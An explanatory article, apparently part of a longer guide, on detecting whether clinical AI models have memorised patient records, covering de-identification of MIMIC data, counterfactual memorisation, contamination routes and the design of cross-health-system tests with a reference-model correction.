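# Testing clinical AI for memorised patient records by comparing its performance across health systems

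## What does it mean for a clinical model to have memorised a record?

Clinical AI models take information about a patient and return a prediction or an answer, such as the risk of dying in hospital or the most likely diagnosis. Developers train and test many of them on electronic health records (EHRs), which contain each patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and clinical notes. Some of these models are general large language models, whose makers seldom disclose the training text. Others are EHR foundation models, large models that researchers train on sequences of coded medical events and then use for many prediction tasks.

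A good score on hospital records normally counts as evidence that a model can reason from a patient's findings. That evidence weakens if the model's training data included the test records or text derived from them, which is called contamination. Contamination describes the data, whereas memorisation means that the model's output on a record changes because that record, or another record of the same patient, was in the training data.

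### What a de-identified record still contains

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a research database drawn from a Boston hospital, which gives a good idea of what an EHR holds. The database covers 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients between 2008 and 2019. Its tables list laboratory results, cultures, drug orders, ward transfers and up to 39 billed diagnoses per stay, most with a date or time. For later years, they also give the time when a nurse scanned the barcode on each dose. Discharge summaries and radiology reports come as free text.

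Before a hospital can share such data freely, it has to de-identify them by removing or altering information that could identify a person. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two lawful ways to do this. An expert can document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, record numbers and every part of a date except the year, provided it does not know of a way to identify someone from the rest. Even when applied correctly, both methods leave a risk of identification that "is not zero".

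The MIMIC-IV team gave every patient and every stay a random number, replaced each identifier their software found in free text with three underscores, and cut the social history and discharge instructions from the discharge summaries. They also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random offset, which preserves the intervals between them. PhysioNet, the platform that distributes the database, gives the example of two measurements taken four hours apart, which stay four hours apart. Two patients admitted in the fictional year 2130, however, may have come in different real years. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* explains that the shifted dates in the predecessor database also kept the time of day, the weekday and the approximate season.

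Tools for removing names from notes vary widely in how many they find. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that one trained system found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. Even if every name were removed, a model could still memorise a record. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the data better, and any unusual feature of a record can serve as the cue. Clinical histories are full of such features. *Enabling Genomic-Phenomic Association Discovery without Sacrificing Anonymity* gives the example of a small table of patients in which two ordinary billing codes, for atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, are enough to single out one woman and reveal that she has lupus.

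Date shifting does not prevent some models from memorising a patient's record. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, represented each MIMIC-IV patient as a chronological string of codes, with markers for the time between events but no dates. Half of the training patients had strings of 337 codes or more. In one test, the prompt was the shortest opening stretch of a patient's history that matched nobody else's in the training set, so it singled out that patient without using a name.

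### Four routes to one correct answer

Ruth, an invented patient aged 61, arrives at a hospital with fever and back pain. By the third day her record shows a new heart murmur, two blood cultures that grew *Staphylococcus aureus*, and an order for a heart ultrasound through the gullet. It also shows gout, an old hernia repair and a low sodium level. A model receives the record up to this point and has to name the final diagnosis. It correctly answers "infective endocarditis", an infection of the heart valves.

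A model that correctly infers a patient's diagnosis may have used general medical knowledge. Certain bacteria in the blood together with a new murmur suggest endocarditis in any hospital. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, use tuberculosis to distinguish this from memorisation. A model should infer tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that same patient had tuberculosis in the training data. The difference can be hard to see from outside the model. When their test model predicted HIV for a patient, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and they counted the prediction as meaningful reasoning.

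A model could also answer correctly because it has learned the hospital's habits. Suppose the staff there order this ultrasound through a standard bundle that they rarely use except for suspected endocarditis. A model that has learned this from other patients can answer correctly without using the murmur or the cultures, even if Ruth's record was never in its training data. Such clues carry a lot of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models with only administrative and care-team activity data came close to the published results of models with full records. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of chest X-rays from different hospital systems, a model that used only each system's pneumonia rate, and none of the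 images, scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the test images were new to the models, so this score did not come from remembering any patient.

The model may instead be recalling Ruth's own outcome. Her stay was in the training data, where no other patient had gout, a hernia repair, that sodium level and the same sequence of early tests, and the model learned to associate this combination with endocarditis. In that case, it would give the same answer even if the murmur and the cultures were deleted from her record.

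The last route is word-for-word reproduction of text. Given the first lines of Ruth's discharge summary, the model continues with the rest, including the diagnosis. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for continuations that matched 30 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) of the original. On MIMIC-III notes, the rate was 15.32% for Me-LLaMA, a language model with further training on medical text, and 0.10% for Llama 2, the general model they compared it with.

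Text that matches a training record is an imperfect sign that a model has memorised the patient. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on notes that still contained names and prompted it with details of a patient's latest appointment. Of the matched tokens, 36% were template language, such as a stock line denying chest pain and shortness of breath. A model can also disclose a diagnosis in a paraphrase that doesn't match the record's wording. They therefore scored diagnoses separately from text, and compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it to account for what a model could guess from age and sex alone.

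| What produced the answer | Ruth's record needed in training? | Useful for a new patient at her hospital? | Useful for a new patient elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Familiarity with the hospital | No | Yes | Seldom |
| Recall of Ruth's outcome | Yes | Only for a close likeness | Only for a close likeness |
| Word-for-word reproduction | Yes | No | No |

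### The counterfactual definition

One correct answer cannot show which route a model took, and a model may use several at once. The standard definition of memorisation gets round this by asking what would have happened without the record. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) states it as a difference between two averages:

mem(*x*) = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

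Here *x* is one record. The averages are over many models, each trained by the same procedure on a different random portion of the data, so that chance differences between training runs average out.

Suppose researchers train 200 models and include Ruth's record in the training data of 100 of them. If 88 of those 100 name her diagnosis correctly, and 31 of the other 100 do, her memorisation score is 0.88 − 0.31 = 0.57. For a man with textbook pneumonia, the counts might be 97 and 95, which gives 0.02. Most models trained on both records diagnose both patients correctly, but training on the record makes a large difference only for Ruth. Medical knowledge and familiarity with the hospital contribute to both rates, so the subtraction cancels them out.

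*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced this idea for labels, the correct answers attached to training examples, and suggested treating a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. It also showed that memorisation, averaged over a training set, equals the expected gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data from the same source. The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen records therefore measures memorisation directly, as long as the two sets differ in nothing else.

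*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition from a record to a patient. In its illustration, Alice contributes three normal heart tracings to the training data and later returns with a heart attack. The model trained on her healthy tracings gives the heart attack a lower probability than a model that was not, so memorisation can lead to wrong answers as well as right ones. The paper's experiments also show that contamination and memorisation are only loosely connected. Inclusion in training detectably changed the predictions for 94% of training records in a random forest model, but for under 1% in a logistic regression model.

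### Why memorising is not simply a fault

Feldman's main result is that a good model often memorises some of its training data. Many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few common types of case and a great many rare ones, some of which appear only once in the training set. A learning procedure cannot tell from a single example whether the case is a one-off or a rare type that will recur. Storing the answer does little harm if the case never recurs, but a model that hasn't stored it will get the next case wrong if the type does recur. For a hospital model, the single example might be the only patient in the database with a particular inherited disease.

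Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 possible types, whose frequencies fall off as word frequencies do. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. A procedure that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is around 15% in this case.

Experiments on image recognition support the theory. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) identified memorised training images that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images, and most of them helped with only one test image. Not memorising lowers accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove for a simple linear model, and observe in small neural networks, that a model can correctly handle a new combination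 of rare features that it memorised separately. However, memorising can lower accuracy where many labels are wrong, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out, and billing diagnoses contain mistakes.

For testing, it matters whether a stored case helps the model with new patients. A case that helps with the next similar patient has made the model better at medicine, whereas one that helps only when the same patient's record appears in a test raises the score without making the model more useful.

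### Reading the scores

Ten invented patients are enough to explain the four measures that recur in this field. Four patients died, and the model had given them risks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. It had given the six survivors risks of 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher risk score than a random patient without it. There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the patient who died has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

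Calculating accuracy requires a cut-off. If the model predicts death for every risk above 0.5, it flags five patients, three of whom died, and misses one other death. Seven of the ten predictions are correct, so accuracy is 70%. F1 does not count the survivors whom the model correctly did not flag. It combines precision, the share of flags that were right (three of five), with recall, the share of deaths that were flagged (three of four). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.

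Comparing a model's accuracy across groups of patients can be misleading, because accuracy depends on how common the outcome is in each group. In MIMIC-IV, 2.1% of all hospital stays ended in death, against 11.6% of intensive care stays. A rule that predicts survival for everybody is therefore 97.9% accurate on all hospital stays and 88.4% accurate on intensive care stays. Its accuracy falls by more than nine points even though it uses no memorised records. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both groups because it can't distinguish patients who die from those who survive.

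A confidence interval shows how far off a score might be because the sample was limited. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. An accuracy of 70% has an interval of roughly 40% to 89% with ten patients, and about 67% to 73% with 1,000, so a large sample can make even a slight effect clear. Stibbe and colleagues attached random labels to patients' records and then tested whether the model could recover them. They report an AUROC of 0.549 (interval 0.547 to 0.551) for training patients and 0.500 (0.493 to 0.507) for patients outside the training data. The memorisation is weak, since 0.549 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but chance is a very poor explanation for it because the whole interval for training patients lies well above 0.5.

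### From the definition to a test across health systems

Outsiders cannot retrain a company's language model without one hospital's records, so they cannot do the counterfactual subtraction for the models whose training data are most in doubt. They can instead compare a model's performance across health systems (organisations of one or more hospitals and clinics that share records and ways of recording care). They score the model on a home dataset, whose records it may have trained on, and on an outside dataset from another health system, whose records it probably never had. Medical knowledge should help on both datasets, while memory of particular patients should raise the home score and have almost no effect on the outside score. A model that relies on such memory should therefore show a larger drop on the outside dataset than differences in patients and record-keeping would explain. Ruth's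 case shows the test's weakness, because familiarity with her hospital would also help on the home dataset but not the outside one, even if the model had memorised no patient's record.

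## Which hospital records could a model already have seen?

The usual home dataset is MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, two collections of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can apply for access to both, but neither is open to the public. A general language model may plausibly have seen some of the records, but this is hard to prove or rule out. It could have seen records from the outside datasets too, because most of those that a researcher can obtain are also open to other researchers, and at least one is open to everyone.

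### MIMIC and its access rules

*MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than 40,000 patients who stayed in the hospital's critical care units between 2001 and 2012. It contains laboratory results, drugs, vital signs recorded roughly every hour, clinical notes and dates of death, including deaths after discharge. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1 of the MIMIC-IV database, which covers 364,627 patients who came to intensive care or the emergency department between 2008 and 2022. Its free-text notes are in a separate dataset that researchers can link to the main one.

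The version history helps to date any exposure. Stays from 2020 to 2022 first appeared in version 3.0, in July 2024, so a model whose training text was all collected before then cannot have learned them from the released database. In November 2022 the MIMIC team removed 15,748 patients to keep as an internal test set. These patients would make a very good comparison group because they come from the same hospital as the released patients, but only the team can use the test set, and the version released in June 2022 included them.

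To get either database, a researcher has to complete a course on protecting human research participants and sign a data use agreement. PhysioNet requires users to promise that they won't share access or try to identify any person or institution. Users must also put the code behind any openly published result in a public repository. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), users should treat datasets and models derived from the records as sensitive, and share them only on PhysioNet under the original agreement.

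These rules prevent the automated crawlers that collect web pages for training from reaching the files. But a user can still break the agreement or post an extract by mistake, and some developers openly train on MIMIC.

### How the records could reach a general model

Deliberate training is the best-documented way that models have seen hospital records. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) lists the notes of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV among the training data of Me-LLaMA, the medical language model that reproduced passages of MIMIC-III. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models on clinical prediction, reports that ClinicalBERT, GatorTron and Clinical-Longformer also learned from MIMIC-III notes. The public releases of these models do not identify the patients or admissions in the training text, so Zhu and colleagues could not remove those patients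 from their test.

A small part of MIMIC-IV is open to anyone. *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 patients, without their notes, and comes with a list of their patient numbers. That is under 0.03% of the patients in the full database, too few to raise an overall score noticeably. These are the patients a general model is most likely to have seen, so a tester can use the list to leave them out or score them separately.

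Code and published examples contain less patient data. Because PhysioNet requires open code, public repositories hold many scripts that name MIMIC's tables, measurement codes and patient selection rules. A model trained on them may describe the database fluently without having seen any patient records. Some papers also show what a record looks like. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a diagnosis benchmark built from 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, includes a complete visit in an appendix, in the text form that the models receive. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) instead uses a synthetic example to comply with the data use agreement.

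Derived datasets differ in how much of a record they preserve. Turtel and colleagues turned the notes from 702 MIMIC-III admissions into 6,900 questions about what happened next, so each question and its answer reveal something about a patient. Jia and colleagues posted a dataset called MedLingo on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its 100 questions are about the meaning of abbreviations found in MIMIC-IV discharge notes, so a model could learn all the answers without learning anything about a patient.

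Researchers may also send records to a model themselves, though this contaminates a later model only if the provider stores the records and trains on them. In April 2023, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* told users that the agreement forbids sending the data to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. It suggested alternatives such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, with human review of the data switched off. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running models locally, and requires anyone who uses a cloud service to make sure that it retains nothing, does not train on the data and allows no human review. PhysioNet warns that many services keep data by default, and that it cannot verify what they do. Both notices answer questions from users, so they show that people want to use these services, but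 they don't show that any records have leaked.

### What searches of training text have found

A few developers publish their models' training text, which anyone can search. Jia and colleagues searched such collections for clinical shorthand. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in MIMIC-IV's discharge notes. They estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a collection of about 2.3 trillion tokens, use it in this sense, and that none do in C4 or RedPajama. Across all 100 MedLingo abbreviations, an abbreviation's frequency in the discharge notes had almost no relation to its frequency in Dolma (a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match).

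AVSS hardly appears in these collections. A full copy of the discharge notes would have added thousands of uses, so this is good evidence that nobody had copied the notes in wholesale. The count would not detect a few stray notes.

Jia and colleagues also searched Dolma and C4 for ten random sentences from the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), a set of de-identified note snippets, and found no exact matches. With such a small sample, they would still have found none about 6% of the time if a quarter of the CASI sentences had been in the collections. An exact search also misses reformatted or paraphrased sentences.

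Searching by similarity, by contrast, can flag records that aren't copies. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from published articles. In one benchmark, SLAKE, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match by one measure of similarity and 4.2% by a stricter one. They inspected the 20 images flagged by the stricter measure and found that the matches were the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. Clinical notes are also full of standard phrases, so testers who search for similar notes would need to check the matches by hand too.

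None of this settles which hospital records closed models were trained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data is not public, answered 96% of the MedLingo questions correctly and was the only model tested that correctly interpreted AVSS. It may have been trained on more clinical notes than the open models, or it may have learned more from rare mentions, as larger models in the study tended to do. Jia and colleagues did not test it on CASI because they could not rule out contamination.

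Turtel and colleagues similarly warn that either GPT-5 or gpt-oss-120b may have learned from MIMIC-III or from works derived from it. OpenAI discloses neither model's training data, though anyone can download gpt-oss-120b. Such possible exposure makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. In Zhu and colleagues' test on MIMIC-III admission notes, DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.908, against 0.880 for GatorTron. They consider the result notable because GatorTron had trained on MIMIC-III notes, whereas DeepSeek-R1 worked "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task. But a zero-shot model's general training may still have included the same notes.

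### Candidates for the outside dataset

Whether a dataset counts as outside depends on the model's training data. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* that CLMBR-T, an EHR foundation model from Stanford, was trained on the unreleased records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of Stanford records, is therefore not an outside dataset for CLMBR-T, though it can be one for a model trained on MIMIC. In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on eICU, a database from many US hospitals, and used MIMIC-IV as their outside dataset. The table gives the likely exposure for a general language model.

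| Dataset | Origin | Size | Access | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | Over 200,000 admissions | Through PhysioNet | Possible, by the same routes as MIMIC |
| EHRSHOT | Stanford | 6,739 patients, coded data only | Released to researchers | Possible |
| INSPIRE | Seoul National University Hospital | About 100,000 surgical patients | Through PhysioNet | Possible, by the same routes as MIMIC |
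| ER-Reason | University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 2022–2024 | 3,437 patients, 25,174 notes | Released to researchers | Unlikely before its release in 2025 |
| Tongji | One hospital in Wuhan, China | 485 patients with COVID-19 | Anyone, on GitHub | Likely |
| Private records | Any hospital | Varies | The hospital only | Least likely |

eICU offers the widest spread of hospitals, and it labels each one by region of the United States, so a tester can check whether a drop is similar across regions. The hospitals are anonymous, however, and PhysioNet's rule against identifying institutions prevents a tester from working out whether one of them also supplied another dataset. INSPIRE moves the test to another country, but its records concern patients around the time of an operation, so they suit only some comparisons with MIMIC.

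The most useful candidate for tests on notes is *ER-REASON* (Mehandru, Zack and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of notes from 3,984 emergency visits between March 2022 and March 2024. These include discharge summaries, imaging reports and the emergency doctors' own notes. Models trained before the dataset's release are very unlikely to have seen them, but later models may have.

An outside dataset that the model has also seen can hide memorisation. If memorisation adds six points to a model's score on MIMIC and five to its score on the outside records, it widens the gap between the two scores by only one point, which a tester would probably attribute to chance.

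The Tongji dataset is the clearest case of this danger. Its records are public on GitHub, as Zhu and colleagues note, so a crawler could collect them without anyone's permission. A model is therefore more likely to have seen them than the restricted MIMIC files, even though the dataset looks like an ideal choice because its patients come from a different country and had a disease that hardly features in MIMIC-III or the earlier years of MIMIC-IV. The dataset is also poorly suited to detecting memorisation because its prediction task is so easy. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a conventional model reached an AUROC of 0.994 with only ten training examples, which leaves almost no room for memorisation to raise the score.

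Xu and colleagues found evidence that models do pick up medical test sets posted in the open. They scored a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images, in its published order and in thousands of shuffled orders. All five medical and general models they tried favoured the published order, while an older model, used as a control, did not. (More direct attempts to make a model continue MIMIC text come later.)

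Wholly private records avoid these public routes, but nobody else can repeat a test that uses them. A hospital that tests a closed model also has to send its records to the company that runs it. Unless the company deletes them, it may train its next model on them, which would make them less useful for testing that model.

### The overlap between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

Many papers report results on both MIMIC databases. For example, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 28,626 hospital episodes from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, and within each database put no patient in both the training and test data. That is a sound way to test a model within each database, but the two databases do not represent two health systems. Both come from the same hospital, and their years overlap from 2008 to 2012, so a patient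 in intensive care in 2010 can appear in both. The random patient numbers and shifted dates make such patients hard to find.

One way to separate MIMIC-III from MIMIC-IV is by the hospital's change of software. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) explains that the hospital's intensive care units recorded data in CareVue from 2001 to 2008 and in MetaVision from 2008 to 2012. MIMIC-IV's intensive care data come from MetaVision, so stays that appear in both databases are in the MetaVision part of MIMIC-III. *OmniTFT* (2025) reports a stricter cut, in which the model trained on MIMIC-IV and the test on MIMIC-III used only patients from 2001 to 2005. Other researchers would find this harder to check, because MIMIC-III identifies the recording system but shifts the dates, which hides the true year.

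*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) reports testing models trained on MetaVision patients from MIMIC-III on 21,682 MIMIC-IV patients whose stays could not have begun before 2013. This cutoff is possible because MIMIC-IV gives each patient a reference year in shifted time and the three-year period in which that year actually fell. If a patient's reference year is 2158 and the period is 2011–2013, a stay in 2159 took place between 2012 and 2014 and is excluded because it might date from 2012. A stay in 2160 took place in 2013 at the earliest, so it qualifies.

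The rule separates stays but not necessarily people. A patient treated in 2010 and again in 2016 could be in both the MIMIC-III training data and the MIMIC-IV test. This matters because a model can react to a patient's earlier records. A tester can reduce the problem by dropping everyone with any MIMIC-IV stay that might predate 2013, but that would still miss a patient whose only earlier stay was in 2005, for example, because MIMIC-IV does not go back that far.

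Splitting patients within a single database is more reliable. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) took one stay per patient from MIMIC-IV, so no patient could be in both the development and test sets. It used patients from the 2008–2016 periods for development and 10,895 from later periods for testing. If a model is known to have trained only on the earlier group, the later patients are new to it, though they come from the same hospital. A closed model may have seen both groups. Even with a clean split, testing on another health system's records requires a dataset such as eICU, which *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* used for that purpose, with 43,878 test patients.

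## How is a test across health systems built?

Much of the work in a test across health systems lies in making sure that the model faces the same task in both places. A tester has seven things to do:

1. Choose a home dataset and an outside dataset.
2. Use the same outcome, time window and exclusions in both.
3. Convert both to a common set of codes and units.
4. Remove any patients who appear in both.
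5. Fix the model version, the prompts and the analysis before looking at results.
6. Score the tested model on both datasets, along with a reference model that has not seen the test records.
7. Compare how far each model's score falls.

### Giving both hospitals the same task

To test predictions of death in hospital, the tester has to decide when to make the prediction and for which patients. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, included only stays of more than 48 hours, made the prediction at the 48-hour mark, and required two years of earlier records. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, made most of their predictions at 23:59 on the day of admission, and excluded anyone who had died or gone home by then. A model usually has more information at 48 hours, and patients who are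 still in hospital at that point differ from those who leave sooner. A tester who used one rule in the home health system and another elsewhere could therefore create a drop in performance, or hide one. In *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, van de Water found that the dataset, the selection of patients and the preprocessing often affect scores more than the type of model does.

Software such as *ACES* (2024) can keep the definitions consistent. A researcher writes the task down once, and the software extracts the matching patients from any dataset that stores records as a series of events. But definitions sometimes need to differ between hospitals. Guo and colleagues used data from a children's hospital in Toronto and from MIMIC, which covers adults, so they defined an abnormal laboratory result by each hospital's own reference range.

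The tester also has to check what information the model has at the moment of prediction. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends supplying only the data available at that point in the patient's care. Billing diagnoses, for example, are usually final only after discharge. If the home records included them but the outside records did not, the home score would rise, which would look just like memorisation.

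### Translating codes and units

Hospitals record the same event under different codes, so researchers convert their data to shared formats. The OMOP data model gives each clinical concept a standard code, and the MEDS format reduces a record to rows that each hold a patient, a time, a code and a value. Jeanselme and colleagues also converted each laboratory test in their Columbia University records to its most common unit and translated older diagnosis codes into the current system. They wanted to test MOTOR, a model from another institution, but lacked enough information about the laboratory units in its original training data.

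Even after conversion, a model may be unable to use much of the outside record. Guo and colleagues mapped data from both of their hospitals to OMOP, yet a conventional EHR foundation model trained in Toronto had to discard 69% of the events in MIMIC because they were not in its vocabulary. A model that receives less than a third of the events will probably perform worse whether or not it has memorised any patient records.

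Keeping only the variables the hospitals have in common avoids this, but it can discard most of the data. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a model trained on 951 clinical variables from MIMIC, of which only 38 had a match in HiRID, a Swiss intensive care database. The home score has to come from the same reduced set, since otherwise part of the drop is due to lost information. However, the reduction also removes many of the unusual details by which a model might recognise a patient, so it can erase the effect the test is meant to detect. A careful tester would score the home records in both full and reduced form.

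Some differences between datasets remain after any conversion. After alignment, stays in HiRID and eICU contained about the same number of distinct variables, 24 and 25 on average, but HiRID had 3,471 events per stay and eICU had 215.

### Removing shared patients

Only the team that maintains MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV can match patients between them. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, took the MIMIC-III stays from before the hospital changed software in 2008 and removed 6,636 people who also appear in MIMIC-IV. This removes most of the overlap, but they checked against a version of MIMIC-IV that ended in 2019, so someone treated in 2003 and again in 2021 could still be in both the subset and a later version of MIMIC-IV.

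A patient from 2005 can only appear in MIMIC-IV if they survived their earlier stay, so removing these patients takes out survivors and raises the death rate in the remaining group. This bias would affect accuracy in particular, and Johnson and colleagues warn users about it.

### Fixing the decisions in advance

All these steps involve choices. A tester who has already seen the scores may choose the version of the test that shows the expected drop, perhaps without noticing. Making every decision before seeing the scores prevents this.

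Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. They trained a language model to summarise a patient's hospital stay with fewer statements that contradict the record. They developed it on MIMIC-III and then ran what they call a locked transfer to MIMIC-IV. Before looking at any results, they fixed the 1,000 patients, the prompts, the model files, the random seeds, the automated checker's settings and the analysis scripts. They also computed digital fingerprints of the files, which would reveal any later change. They did not train the model further or adjust any prompts for MIMIC-IV.

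On 20 MIMIC-III test patients, training had cut the share of contradicted statements from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the study's own checker, and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. In the locked transfer, the share fell from 1.94% to 0.93% according to the study's checker, and from 11.17% to 10.22% according to GPT-4o. This improvement was much smaller, which might tempt a researcher to adjust the prompts and try again.

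Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, and Liu and colleagues state that their transfer is across time and dataset versions, not institutions. The procedure would work equally well with eICU in place of MIMIC-IV. For a commercial model, the tester should record the exact version and the test dates, because the company may change the model without changing its name. The plan should specify how to count refusals and unreadable answers.

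### From the raw drop to the excess drop

Even with perfect preparation, a fall in score on its own is weak evidence of memorisation. Xiao and Cheng (2026) give an example from outside medicine in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They compared language models' scores on published test questions with their scores on paraphrases of the same questions. On HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most plausible ending to a passage, clean control models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Models deliberately trained on the test showed no larger a drop, because the paraphrasing had made the questions harder for all the models.

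Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the clean model's gap from each tested model's gap. Across four benchmarks, the remaining gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the leaked test questions. For models trained only on the legitimate practice questions, it was −1.2 points, close to the ideal of zero, though there were only two such models.

Two hospitals usually differ by more than a question and its paraphrase do, so a test across health systems needs the same correction:

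excess drop = (tested model at home − tested model outside) − (reference model at home − reference model outside)

In an invented example, two models predict which patients will die. The tester chooses patients so that half of those in each dataset died, which makes the accuracies comparable.

| | Home | Outside | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Reference model | 79% | 75% | 4 points |
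| Excess drop | | | 2 points |

The reference model has memorised nobody in either dataset, so its fall of 4 points is an estimate of how much harder the outside records are. If the tested model had suffered only this ordinary fall, its home score would have been 78 + 4 = 82%. It actually scored 84%, and the extra 2 points may come from memorisation. (Whether 2 points is more than chance would produce depends on the number of records, which comes later.)

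### Finding a reference model

A suitable reference model is hard to find. Xiao and Cheng first tried to use models that were older than the benchmarks and so could not have seen them. In a collection of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no such model. A larger collection of 69 contained a few, but they were old and much weaker than the rest.

The problem is worse for MIMIC-III, which has been available for about a decade, so every current language model could have been trained on it. One solution is to use MIMIC-IV patients whose first recorded stay was between 2020 and 2022, with a reference language model whose training text predates the release of those stays. Another is to train a reference model on the records of a third hospital, so that the tester controls exactly what the training data contains.

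A reference model from the outside hospital is a poor choice. Suppose it scores 74% on the home records and 79% on the outside ones because it has learned the outside hospital's habits. Its drop is then −5 points, so the tested model's excess drop becomes 6 + 5 = 11 points. Most of that would reflect the reference model's advantage at its own hospital.

### When the two models do not shift equally

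The excess drop measures memorisation only if the move between hospitals would have cost both models the same number of points without it. Written out in full:

excess drop = (gain from memory at home − gain from memory outside) + (tested model's ordinary drop − reference model's ordinary drop)

In the invented example, suppose that the tested model's ordinary drop was 5 points rather than 4. Memory then accounts for only 1 of the 2 points. If the ordinary drop was 6, memory accounts for nothing, and if it was 3, memory accounts for 3 points. Unequal shifts are likely when one model depends more on the home hospital's habits, or can't read codes that the other can. (Later sections go through the causes.)

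They are also likely when one model is much better than the other, because the same drop in accuracy is a larger proportional rise in errors for the better model. If a tested model falls from 95% to 90% and a weak reference model falls from 70% to 64%, the excess drop is −1 point, which suggests no memorisation. Yet the tested model's errors have doubled, while the reference model's have grown by only a fifth. Neither measure is obviously right, so the tester should choose one in advance and look for a reference model of similar ability.

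A tester cannot observe the tested model's ordinary drop directly, but can say how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) do this in an audit that compares public test questions with freshly written versions. They estimate the ordinary gap between the two from private questions that no model can have seen. They then allow the true ordinary gap on the public test to differ from this estimate by up to a margin, called the transport radius, and report the result for a range of margins they chose before seeing the data.

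If the two models' ordinary drops between hospitals differ by at most *r* points, an excess drop of 2 points means that memory added between 2 − *r* and 2 + *r* points to the drop, before allowing for chance. To claim memorisation, the tester would then have to show that *r* is below 2. Testing several clean models on the same pair of hospitals would help, since the spread in their drops indicates roughly how large *r* can be.

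### ConStat: predicting the home score from many models

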